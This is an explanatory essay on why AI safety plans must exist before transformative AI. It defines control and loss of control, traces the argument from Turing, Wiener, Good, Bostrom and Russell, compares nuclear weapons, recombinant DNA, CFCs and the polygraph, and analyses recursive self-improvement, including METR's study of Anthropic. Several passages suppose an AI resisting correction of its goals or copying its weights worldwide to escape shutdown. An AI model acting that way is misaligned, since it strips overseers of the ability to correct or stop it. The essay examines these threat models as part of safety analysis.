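# Why a safety plan must exist before AI can radically reshape the world: the argument from control and timing

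## The claim, its terms and its premises

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm. One of its oldest arguments is about timing. Engineers make most technologies safe by trial and error. When an aircraft crashes, for example, investigators find the cause and engineers improve the next design. This works as long as people can still make changes after the first bad failure. Since the 1950s, a number of mathematicians and computer scientists have suspected that people might not be able to do so if the failure involves a sufficiently capable machine.

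The claim is that if an AI system could change civilisation quickly, and people could not then correct or stop it, safeguards must be in place before it exists. A modern statement of this claim is *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* by Bengio, Hinton and 23 colleagues (2023), which *Science* published the following year. The paper argues that society should prepare for the largest risks "well before they materialize", because being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early. It does not quantify either outcome, so the comparison is a judgement.

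### What the terms mean

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, whatever its internal design. A system that could do most of the work of the world's research laboratories, cheaply and in millions of copies, would probably qualify. Bengio and colleagues count protein folding among the narrow tasks at which AI already beats people, but programs that predict how proteins fold do not qualify, because they change biology and leave most of working life roughly as it was. The definition does not imply that transformative AI is dangerous, and such a system could be entirely obedient.

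Control is the practical ability of people to correct, restrict or stop an AI system. Suppose a company notices that an AI agent (a program that takes actions by itself, such as running code or sending e-mail) is deleting customers' files. The company has control if it can withdraw the agent's passwords and restore the files from a backup. If nobody dares to use an emergency switch because hospitals and banks would go down along with the AI, people have lost control even though the switch works. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that people need to be able to detect a dangerous process, find where it is and interrupt it, and that they can lose that ability while shutdown remains technically possible.

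Other definitions of control exist. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which is close to the definition above. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control much more broadly, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Under that definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, because AI disrupts the things they depend on. Chin and colleagues add that losses of control in their sense have been possible for a long time. That may well be right, but it makes their definition a poor fit for an argument about timing, since something that has long been possible cannot mark a date by which a plan has to exist.

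Loss of control, then, is a state in which no person or institution can correct or stop an AI system without unacceptable harm or expense. A chatbot fault that the developer patches the next day does not qualify. Usage varies here too. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) treats a chatbot that gets round a guardrail as technically a loss of control, but also describes a scale from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that sorts cases by severity. "Deviation" covers harm too small to have national consequences, "bounded" loss of control covers severe damage that people could contain with difficulty, and "strict" loss of control covers damage that is both extreme and permanent. The argument about timing concerns strict loss of control and the worst bounded cases. The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment that Bengio leads, has usefully changed its wording. Its 2025 edition required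 that there be "no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition, quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible", which can include cases where a remedy exists.

The point of no return is the last moment at which an intervention could still restore control. Suppose an AI system is copying its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, to computers around the world. Before the first copy leaves the building, unplugging a network cable stops the spread. Once there are thousands of copies in places nobody can list, switching off the original achieves very little. Harm can also be irreversible while control is intact, and people who write about AI risk do not always distinguish the two. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) describes an automatic bottle factory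 whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. He cannot recover the money, but he could have stopped the machines on any day of those six months, and he still can.

A safety plan consists of the measures, triggers, authority and resources that people settle in advance to keep an AI system from causing catastrophe. For example, a developer could commit to keeping any model that can break into well-defended networks off the internet until specified protections work. An outside body would have the staff to run the test and the power to enforce the result. Bengio and colleagues call the developer's part an "if-then" commitment. A promise to pause "if things start to look dangerous" is not a safety plan, because it doesn't specify a trigger or who decides.

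### How the argument took shape

In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a 1951 BBC lecture, Alan Turing supposed that people might keep thinking machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments", but the humiliation troubled him most. He thought the danger was "remote but not astronomically remote", and would almost certainly arrive within a thousand years if it arrived at all. He went further the same year in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a radio discussion programme. In the passage that Muehlhauser (2012) reprints in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Turing expected machines to outstrip human powers soon after machine thinking began, and "at some stage" to take control. He drew no conclusion about preparing for either development.

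Wiener drew that conclusion nine years later. Machines already did some tasks much faster than people. He granted that people could in principle understand any machine they built, but the understanding might arrive long after the machine had finished. He also observed that stopping a machine requires both a means of stopping it and the information that it is time to do so. He compared lacking that information to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles are sound but he cannot stand up because he does not sense how he is leaning. Wiener inferred that if people use a machine they cannot effectively interfere with once it has started, because its action is "so fast and irrevocable", they had better be quite sure beforehand that the purpose they put into it is the one they want.

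Wiener's best illustration is nuclear war. Nobody could train a machine to fight one from real experience, because humanity would probably be gone before the machine had enough to learn from. The programmers would have to use war games, and if the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points in a way that destroyed the country. Trial and error fails here however clever the machine is. Wiener's evidence was weaker. He pointed to draughts programs that could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and learning, and said that these had escaped "completely effective control". The programs had certainly surprised their makers, but anyone could still unplug them.

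In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the statistician I. J. Good (1962) proposed a mechanism for this speed. He suggested building a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, then one with that of a baby Newton, teaching it how it was made and asking it to design a bigger and cheaper successor. He predicted that an "explosive development in science" would follow. An associate editor of the volume responded that some problems, such as those in psychical research, might be so hard that even an excellent machine would take a very long time over them. Economists now make a version of this objection with better examples.

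In a later paper, usually dated 1965, Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, which could design better ones again. This process, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, is called recursive self-improvement, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". People would never have to invent anything after the first such machine, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People often omit this condition when quoting Good; the version on the quotation site organism.earth ends just before it. The condition is also an odd safety plan, because the machine must already be docile before anyone can rely on its advice about keeping it docile. Good's paper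 opens with the statement that human survival depends on building the machine early.

Two books brought these pieces together. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that people must work out how to control an AI before they turn it on because, as Reason's *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?* summarizes it, a running AI will resist attempts to change its final goals. This resistance is a second route to irreversibility, in addition to Wiener's concern that a machine would be too fast for its operators. "We may only ever get one shot at this," Bostrom said in an interview carried by the Oxford Martin School. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell answered the objection that all this is decades away. In a line quoted by The Next Web, he says the right time to worry about a serious problem depends on how long a solution takes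 to prepare as well as on when the problem arrives. In *Scientific American*, he also dismissed the suggestion that people could simply switch a superintelligent machine off, "as if superintelligent machines are too stupid to think of that possibility".

### The five premises

Taken apart, the argument has five premises.

1. Speed: AI could change the world quickly.
2. Irreversibility: past some point, people could not correct it.
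3. Warning: clear evidence of the danger may come close to that point.
4. Lead time: safeguards take longer to decide on, build and get working than the time then left.
5. Stakes: the probability and size of the harm justify the cost of preparing.

The intervention window is the time between evidence strong enough to prompt action and the point of no return. If the lead time is longer than this window, anyone who waits for the evidence before starting will finish too late. Premises 2, 3 and 4 together therefore imply that anyone who wants to keep control has to start on the slow safeguards before clear evidence arrives. Adding premise 5 leads to the conclusion that this work should start before then.

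The conclusion follows without premise 1. If the warning comes late and the safeguards are slow, it makes no difference whether the change itself took three years or thirty. But speed makes premises 3 and 4 believable, which is why so much of the debate is about it. The conclusion is also slightly weaker than the claim as people usually put it. The premises show that safeguards must work before the point of no return, which could fall months or years after a dangerous system first exists. Concluding that they must work before such a system exists requires a further premise, that the two moments may lie close together. Bostrom assumes this, since the machine he describes resists correction from the day it starts running. Someone who doubts it can still accept that certain safeguards must come early and leave others until there is a system to study.

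The argument does not require certainty about its premises. For illustration, if a reader gives premises 2, 3 and 4 an 80% chance each and treats them as independent, the chance that all three hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about half. Premise 5 concerns whether such odds, combined with the chance that a system past control would do great harm, are bad enough to justify preparation. It also assumes that safeguards designed before the system is finished would lower the risk. Bengio and colleagues admit that they do not know whether technical work can solve the main problems in time.

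If a premise turns out to be false, something usually survives. Each row below supposes that only the premise in question fails.

| Premise that fails | What is left of the conclusion |
|---|---|
| Speed | The late warning and slow safeguards now have to rest on other grounds, such as the Collingridge dilemma (a technology is easiest to change before anyone knows its effects). There is more time to learn along the way. |
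| Irreversibility | Ordinary regulation by trial and error will do. Preparation still pays where one failure could be very expensive, as it was for the owner of the bottle factory. |
| Warning | People can wait for the evidence, provided that someone is looking for it and has agreed beforehand what would count. |
| Lead time | Most safeguards can wait. What must exist early is a body able to decide quickly and put them in place. |
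| Stakes | Only measures that are cheap, or that help with present harms as well, are worth taking now. |

The argument loses the most in the irreversibility row, because it depends on a deadline, and there is no deadline without a point of no return. In the warning and lead-time rows, a fair amount of early work remains, because monitoring and the authority to act are safeguards that somebody has to set up.

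### Three neighbouring claims

The argument requires safeguards to be ready before the system, which can be achieved by slowing the system or speeding up the safeguards, though people often hear it as a demand to stop AI. A reconstruction of Bostrom's book at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) includes his principle of holding back dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. It also includes an opposing consideration, that society will prepare seriously only once work on superintelligence is under way, so starting that work early gives more time to prepare. The Next Web reports that Russell rejects a ban on AI research because nobody knows in advance which ideas and equations to ban. Bengio and colleagues do want governments to be able to halt development when worrying capabilities appear, which is different from calling for a halt now. The argument does require developers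 to wait if the system is nearly ready and the safeguards are not.

Someone can also accept the argument and think catastrophe unlikely. Turing called the danger remote, and Russell, in *Scientific American*, thought there were probably decades in which to plan. When the possible harm is very large, premise 5 can hold at a fairly low probability, though not at an arbitrarily low one. Nor does the argument about lead times depend on predicting the date correctly. Good guessed 1978 in a 1962 essay, conceding that he might be wrong, and in a later paper he thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not within the twentieth century. These misses are a reason to distrust confident forecasts, including confident forecasts that nothing will happen soon.

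The argument does not assume that anyone can write a complete plan today. Bengio and colleagues list problems that need breakthroughs and concede that current tests can reveal a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out. They therefore propose requirements that tighten automatically when AI reaches certain milestones and relax if progress slows. Such a plan can leave technical questions open for years, as long as it states who must answer them and what developers may not do in the meantime.

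## Why technologies become harder to control as they spread

Late warnings and slow safeguards are a problem with other technologies as well as AI. The British scholar David Collingridge gave the best-known account of this problem, called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), where his examples included cars and power stations. He wrote that to avoid a technology's harm, people must know that the harm exists or is coming, and must still be able to change the technology. Early on, the technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about the harm to justify changing it. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) quotes his summary of what happens later: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

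In 1908, for example, people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but they couldn't have foreseen the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the dependence on oil. Now people know about these problems, but changing the car means changing many other things too.

"Costly and slow" is weaker than "impossible", so the dilemma does not by itself produce a point of no return and cannot replace the premise of irreversibility. It does give a reason to expect late warnings and slow remedies, even when a technology spreads over decades, as the car did. And since loss of control includes cases where stopping a system would cost more than anyone will accept, expense alone could in principle put a technology out of control.

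### How entrenchment works

A technology becomes entrenched as people come to depend on it, invest in it and develop interests tied to it, which makes it hard to change. Entrenchment has several causes that call for different remedies.

Money already invested in a technology makes it harder to replace. Suppose that electricity from a new type of power station costs 7 pence a unit, of which 4 pence pays for building the station and 3 pence for running it. A safer design would cost 5 pence in all, so it is the cheaper choice before anything is built. Once the first station is built, the 4 pence can't be recovered, and even a sensible, honest owner will keep running it for 3 pence a unit rather than pay 5 pence for the safer design. According to Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Collingridge thought this problem was worst for technologies that come in large units,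 need a lot of capital, take years to build and depend on specialised infrastructure. His cases included nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle.

As a technology spreads, other technologies also come to depend on it. Petrol stations, motorways and out-of-town supermarkets all depend on people having cars. Each may have been cheap to adapt when it was new, but anyone who wants to change the car now has to change all of them, and their owners may be happy with the car as it is.

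Organised interests also make technologies harder to control. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that a technology gathers defenders before it gathers opponents, because the benefits tend to go to identifiable people straight away, while the harms arrive later and fall on everyone a little. The defenders may also supply most of the expertise. Genus and Stirling recall the leading scientific authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings set a mistaken limit for safe exposure. When one expert dominates a field, evidence of harm can take a long time to be taken seriously.

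Finally, alternatives disappear as a technology spreads. Collingridge described a "hedging circle" in energy planning. Planners who fear a shortage forecast generous growth in demand and build large power stations to meet it. Consumers get used to plentiful electricity, demand rises, and the forecast looks correct. Smaller local plants and energy efficiency look like a gamble, partly because so little money has gone into them. Competition can make this worse if every firm or country tries to get ahead with the same approach and nobody explores another.

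### Decisions that people can take back

Collingridge recommended deliberate trial and error rather than better forecasting. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he thought that mistakes were inevitable, and that people deciding about a new technology usually cannot list the possible outcomes, let alone attach probabilities to them. He advised preferring decisions that are "corrigible", meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo its effects at little expense. For example, a country might build many small power stations instead of a few huge ones, and accept that each unit of electricity will cost more. It should also keep rival technologies available and go on looking for faults after a technology is established.

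Collingridge's policy supports the most important part of the timing argument. Switching on a system that nobody could later correct would be about as irreversible as a decision can be. Someone who follows the policy should refuse to do it, or wait until it can be reversed. They can reach this conclusion without predicting exactly what the system would do.

But the same reasoning counts against detailed plans made years in advance. Planners know as little as everyone else in the early stages, and their rules can become entrenched too. Collingridge's approach gives much less support to technical specifications for unbuilt machines than to early measures that preserve the ability to act, such as monitoring, authority to halt a project and support for alternative designs.

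Croy objects that the approach needs more prediction than Collingridge allows. Flexibility costs money, so a developer has to decide how much of it to pay for. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could have worked out the cost of monitoring it either. Croy adds that some mistakes are trivial or rare, and that some problems, such as finding a cure for AIDS, are so pressing that a less flexible approach is reasonable. He also thinks that with most technologies, people know something about the effects before it is too late to act. For example, people in 1990 could foresee the effects of an electric car much better than anyone could foresee those of the first cars. So he recommends developing some corrigible options without requiring every technology to be corrigible.

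Croy seems right about this, and his objection also applies to AI. Uncertainty alone does not justify an expensive safety plan. Its supporters must also give some reason to think the harm could be severe, which is the premise about stakes. But they need only a rough forecast of how bad a failure could be and whether people could recover from it, which is much less than a detailed plan would need.

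### Four attempts at control

Collingridge's dilemma has exceptions. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that people can control technologies successfully, pointing to the success of industrial democracies in reducing pollution and to the safety record of civil aviation. It considers separately whether people know enough about a risk and whether anyone has the power to act on it. Collingridge tied both to a technology's age, but they don't always change with age as he expected.

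Nuclear weapons are an awkward case for him. On 14 June 1946, when only the United States had them, its representative Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority control the dangerous parts of atomic energy. The United States would give up its bombs in stages, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. Five days later, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order, banning the weapons first and setting up enforcement afterwards. Neither government changed its position. In the vote on 31 December, ten members supported the Baruch Plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which the other delegations understood as a veto. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. The number of bombs grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000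 by 1959 (Zaidi and Dafoe, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021).

By Collingridge's account, control should have been easy at this stage, because there were few weapons, one country owned them all, and the danger was clear after Hiroshima. But acting early was not enough. The plan failed because the two governments distrusted each other and neither would take the first risk. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes.

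Some of the plan's technical assumptions also proved wrong. The American report on which Baruch based his plan relied heavily on "denaturing", adulterating nuclear fuel so that it could run a reactor but could not readily be used in a bomb. Other scientists criticised the idea almost immediately, and it did not work out. The planners also thought uranium was rare enough for an international body to control its supply, but by the 1950s prospectors had found far more of it, according to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026). A treaty based on these two assumptions would have needed rewriting within about ten years, which is roughly what Collingridge would have predicted.

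Governments later introduced partial controls, including the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, which had a narrower role than the authority Baruch proposed, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. Such controls can also lapse. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026) notes that when the New START treaty expired in February 2026, the United States and Russia had no binding arms control agreement for the first time in over 50 years.

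Early control went much better with recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. In the 1970s, Paul Berg and other molecular biologists worried that it might, for instance, give dangerous bacteria resistance to antibiotics. They published a letter asking colleagues to pause the research, and most did. In February 1975, a conference at Asilomar in California proposed a way to assess the risks and match laboratory precautions to them. According to *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, these proposals became the main basis for the official guidelines for research funded by the US National Institutes of Health in June 1976. After months of public hearings, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, adopted a stricter ordinance in February 1977. It required regular inspections, and biotechnology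 companies still flourished there.

These rules came before the techniques were widely used. In the *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) noted that the techniques had no practical application yet. There was therefore no industry to defend them. The researchers were also a small community that relied heavily on public money, so funders could set conditions. It is harder to say whether the rules prevented a disaster. None occurred, but the danger may have been slight all along, and *Social Control of Technological Risks* allows that people may have been lucky.

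Agreement among scientists would probably not have been enough without somebody to enforce it. By 2018, scientists broadly agreed that it was too early to edit the genes of human embryos and let them develop into children. A Chinese scientist did it anyway, and China made it a crime only afterwards.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are the best example of late control that worked. Manufacturers had put these chemicals into refrigerators and spray cans for decades before the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that they could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In 1987, governments agreed to cut CFCs under the Montreal Protocol, and later amendments required phasing them out. The ozone layer is recovering slowly because CFCs stay in the air for a long time.

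The thirteen-year delay fits a pattern that *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds in cases where scientists discover a new way for an established product to do harm. Honest scientific disagreement gets mixed up with lobbying, and both take time to settle. In other respects, CFCs were well suited to regulation. Their effect on ozone depended mainly on chemistry and much less on how people used the products. Fairly few companies made them, and those companies could develop and sell substitutes. The damage also built up gradually. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts late control as a success only where nature can withstand the delay without collapsing suddenly. The case therefore refutes the claim that safeguards must always come first, but not the narrower claim that they must come first for technologies that people could not correct in time.

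The polygraph, or lie detector, had a worse outcome, which is odd because the machine was cheap and needed no infrastructure. John Larson, a physiology student and police officer in California, used his version on a real theft in 1921. American courts were sceptical almost at once. After a murder trial in 1922, a federal court held that scientific evidence had to rest on methods generally accepted by scientists, a standard the polygraph failed. That standard did not apply to employers. In 1983 the US Office of Technology Assessment found limited evidence that polygraph tests were valid, yet estimated that organisations outside the federal government gave more than a million a year for hiring. In 1988 Congress barred most private employers from using the tests but exempted government agencies, and in 2003 the National Academies were still reviewing the machine's reliability.

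People doubted the polygraph almost from its invention, so ignorance does not explain the delay in controlling it. Control worked where someone had the power to refuse its use. Elsewhere, the polygraph spread because employers wanted the lie detection it was supposed to provide.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Only a few companies train the most capable AI systems, just as only a few made CFCs, so a regulator knows whom to address. But unlike in genetic research in 1975, private companies pay for most of the work and already sell the results, so nobody can impose rules on them merely by attaching conditions to research grants.

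The rivalry between governments looks more like that of 1946. In *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma's Policy Dimension*, Shen argues that governments make the dilemma worse when they cite national security to justify policies meant to gain an advantage over other countries. Zaidi and Dafoe find several reasons why AI would be harder to control than nuclear weapons. Other countries can detect a nuclear test, and restricting nuclear materials disrupts relatively little industry. Additional nuclear weapons also add less strategic value once a country can retaliate after an attack, but nobody has identified a similar plateau for AI. Zaidi and Dafoe were more hopeful about the great powers, which they thought in 2021 knew more about each other and had less directly opposed interests than in 1946. But Shen describes governments separating their trade, investment and data systems, which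 makes both advantages look less secure.

AI is also hard to define in a rule. A CFC can be identified by its chemical formula, but "AI" covers a chess program, a medical scanner and a system that writes software. *Social Control of Technological Risks* includes AI among the technologies whose risks differ greatly under a single name. A rule based on the name may restrict harmless uses and miss dangerous ones, and researchers can avoid it with a small technical change, as they did with poorly drafted bans on cloning.

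The comparison with AI is limited because none of the four technologies could act to keep itself in use. Employers kept the polygraph, companies sold CFCs and governments built bombs, so anyone who persuaded or compelled those people could change the outcome. The Morris worm of 1988 is a little closer to the case that worries AI researchers. A graduate student released this self-copying program, and within a day it had halted about 10% of the early internet, although no user had chosen to install it. But the worm could not understand what people were doing to stop it or change its methods in response. An AI system that resisted correction could do both, and its operators would then have to deal with the system as well as everyone who profits from it. If AI systems never resist correction, the historical cases apply to them fairly directly, including the encouraging ones.

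## How quickly AI could change the world

Cars and CFCs took decades to spread, which gave people time to find out what was wrong with them. Whether people would have as much time with AI depends on how fast its capability grows and how fast the world changes once that capability exists. One can be fast while the other is slow. Within three years, an AI company might build a system that outperforms every living scientist, while hospitals, courts and building firms work much as before for another twenty. Capability might also grow slowly and still disrupt a single industry within a few months, when AI becomes just good enough to replace what that industry sells.

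### The self-improvement loop

The case for very fast growth in AI capability rests on recursive self-improvement. I. J. Good thought that once machines could design better machines, an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) objects that it might not, even if AI does all the research, because the easy improvements may run out and each new one may take more work than the last. AI would then have to get better at research just to keep progress at the same pace.

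A simple equation sets these two effects against each other. Let A stand for AI capability, k for the return to research effort and b for how fast ideas get harder to find. Then, with "∝" meaning "is proportional to":

growth rate of A ∝ A^(k − b)

Suppose A measures how efficiently an AI company's software uses its chips, so that doubling A lets the company run twice as many AI researchers on the same hardware. Twice as many researchers will usually make less than twice as many discoveries, because they duplicate each other's work. If k is 0.7, they make 2^0.7, or about 1.6, times as many. But each improvement to the software also makes the next one harder to find. If b is 0.4, doubling A makes it 2^0.4, or about 1.3, times as hard. The extra discoveries outweigh the added difficulty, so the software now improves about 1.2 times as fast as before.

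If k is larger than b, each doubling arrives sooner than the last. If k and b are equal, capability doubles at a steady pace. If b is larger, progress continues but keeps slowing down. The table shows what happens in each case if the first doubling takes 4 months.

| | k − b = 0.3 | k − b = 0 | k − b = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the fifth doubling alone | 1.7 months | 4 months | 9.2 months |
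| Total time for five doublings (32 times the capability) | 14 months | 20 months | 32 months |
| Total time for ten doublings (about 1,000 times) | 19 months | 40 months | 10 years |

The second doubling takes 3.2, 4 or 4.9 months depending on the case, a difference that someone relying on noisy tests of AI capability could easily miss. But the tenth doubling comes after a year and a half in the fastest case and a decade in the slowest. Small differences in k and b therefore have large effects on the timeline, and they are hardest to detect early on, when knowing them would be most useful.

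The equation derives from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, and it leaves a lot out. It holds the number of chips fixed. It also treats progress as having more AI workers rather than smarter ones, which understates what might happen, since the workers could spend some of their time making their successors more intelligent. In the left-hand column, capability becomes infinite after about 21 months. Hardly anyone expects that literally, since something the equation omits would have to limit progress first.

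### The time for one trip round the loop

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the equation treats self-improvement as continuous. In practice, an AI company has to design, train, test and deploy a model before that model can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. He proves that capability cannot become infinite by any particular date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough.

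If every trip takes at least a month, at most twelve fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount, however large, so the total gain for the year is finite. This reasoning fails if the trips keep getting shorter. Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985, in which computers double in speed and AI researchers running on them then work twice as fast. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and infinitely many fit into four years. Capability would then grow without limit even if each trip added only a small fixed amount.

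Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI agent can redesign its own scaffold (the software around a model that lets it use tools and keep notes) in seconds, but it soon runs out of useful changes if the model inside stays the same. Developing a better way to train the model takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades.

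A minimum generation time slows growth considerably in the example above. If each doubling in the left-hand column needs one trip round the loop, and no trip can take less than three months, then five doublings take about 16 months instead of 14, and ten take 31 instead of 19. Growth speeds up for a while, then holds steady at the faster pace, and eventually levels off when AI approaches some other limit.

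This result removes the most extreme forecasts but doesn't help much with the question of safety. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, a decade's progress would arrive every year. The argument about timing requires AI to advance faster than people can prepare safeguards, which could happen at a fast, steady pace as well as in an explosion. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2026, Ord thinks self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, with some stress on "probably".

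Ord also warns against reading too much into early measurements. Suppose some measure of AI capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after that. This is some evidence of an explosion, but cannot confirm one. Rising growth rates always lead to infinity in the simple equation, but they need not in reality, because future growth depends on how the loop works at levels of capability that nobody has reached yet.

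### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether the loop can already sustain itself, meaning that progress would keep accelerating without adding people or chips. Two of the researchers work at Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models.

The argument is roughly as follows. AI companies have about tripled their research effort each year, counting both staff and the computing power used for experiments. The efficiency of their software has also about tripled each year, so doubling the effort has about doubled the efficiency. For the loop to sustain itself, doubling the efficiency must in turn more than double the research effort. Doubling the efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests of AI into one score, so each point must increase research effort by about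 15%.

For example, Claude Opus 4.8, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, scores one point higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain has been smaller. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model, and Anthropic's engineers have since said in a survey that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so on these figures the loop has roughly 60% of the strength it needs.

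The technologist Ramez Naam estimates a much larger shortfall, with the loop needing to be 5 to 10 times stronger. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the answer depends heavily on how much AI helps researchers today. Cunningham and colleagues use the fourfold figure as an upper bound and say it is very likely too high. Their model gives a shortfall of 5 to 10 times if AI had made research 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over the same 16 points, which is plausible.

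The 15% threshold is also uncertain because Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort has only tripled each year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort has more than tripled each year, each unit of it has achieved less, and the threshold should be higher. On the other hand, even if the loop is too weak on average over the 16 points, it may be getting stronger, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

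Measuring how much AI helps is difficult. The cleanest method is a trial in which developers may use AI on some tasks, chosen at random, but not on others. One such trial by METR in 2025 found that AI made experienced programmers slower. When METR (2026) tried again, developers avoided submitting tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said that their "head's going to explode" if they did too much the old way. If the tasks that AI helps with most never enter the trial, the trial will underestimate how much AI helps.

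Asking people directly is easier, but they may overrate themselves or their tools. In May, METR (2026) reported that the technical workers it surveyed typically thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and about 3 times as fast. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they remembered earlier research in which people overestimated how much AI was helping them.

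A third approach is to measure output. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used several standard economic models to calculate that this implies more than a twofold gain in a researcher's total output. He had to assume that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, which is doubtful when AI can produce any number of lines. Some of his colleagues disagree with him, and he notes that only Claude checked his mathematics.

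### METR's study of Anthropic

The best evidence about the loop comes from inside Anthropic, which invited METR to investigate how much AI was speeding up its work. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR had about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026. It published its findings on 5 November. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the report at length in his newsletter thezvi, the information METR could see included test scores for unreleased models, records of software efficiency and computing power, staff surveys, and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key members of staff.

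METR found that since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic had made about two years of progress in one. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. It judged that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration by October 2026, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. AI was mostly assisting people rather than doing research on its own.

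These findings deserve a good deal of weight. METR saw data that no outsider had seen before, and its staff had not expected to find substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. The internal scores for Anthropic's unreleased models also make it hard to argue that capability jumped once and then kept improving at its old pace, which someone could argue from the public models alone.

The study has serious limits, though. The scores come from Anthropic's own version of the ECI and cover well-specified tasks, which are the easiest kind for AI. METR was less certain overall than the interval suggests, and would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Its researchers disagreed about some of this. The attribution to AI is also a judgement, because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have moved without it.

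Outsiders also cannot check the most important parts. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but says the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. His concern is reasonable, but the public still has to rely on METR's word, as METR complains. METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models.

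Doubling the pace is also different from a self-sustaining loop. If AI doubled the speed of Anthropic's research once and then helped no further, the 4-month doublings in the middle column of the table above would become 2-month doublings. That is a big change, but the pace would then stay the same. To show that k is larger than b, one would have to find that each new gain in capability raises the pace again.

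The results are consistent with either account. If we treat a faster pace as equivalent to more research effort, a 1.9-fold gain spread evenly over the 16 points that Cunningham and colleagues use is about 4% a point, far below their threshold. If almost all of the gain came with the last four points, it would be about 16% a point, just above the threshold. The public version of the report does not show which estimate is closer to the truth.

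Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model thought they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain that staff had reported with an earlier model a few months before. Yet the company's rate of progress had only about doubled. This may be partly because few people had used the newest model for long, and because people exaggerate. But if the reports are even half right, something other than the speed of the staff is holding research back.

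### What could weaken the loop

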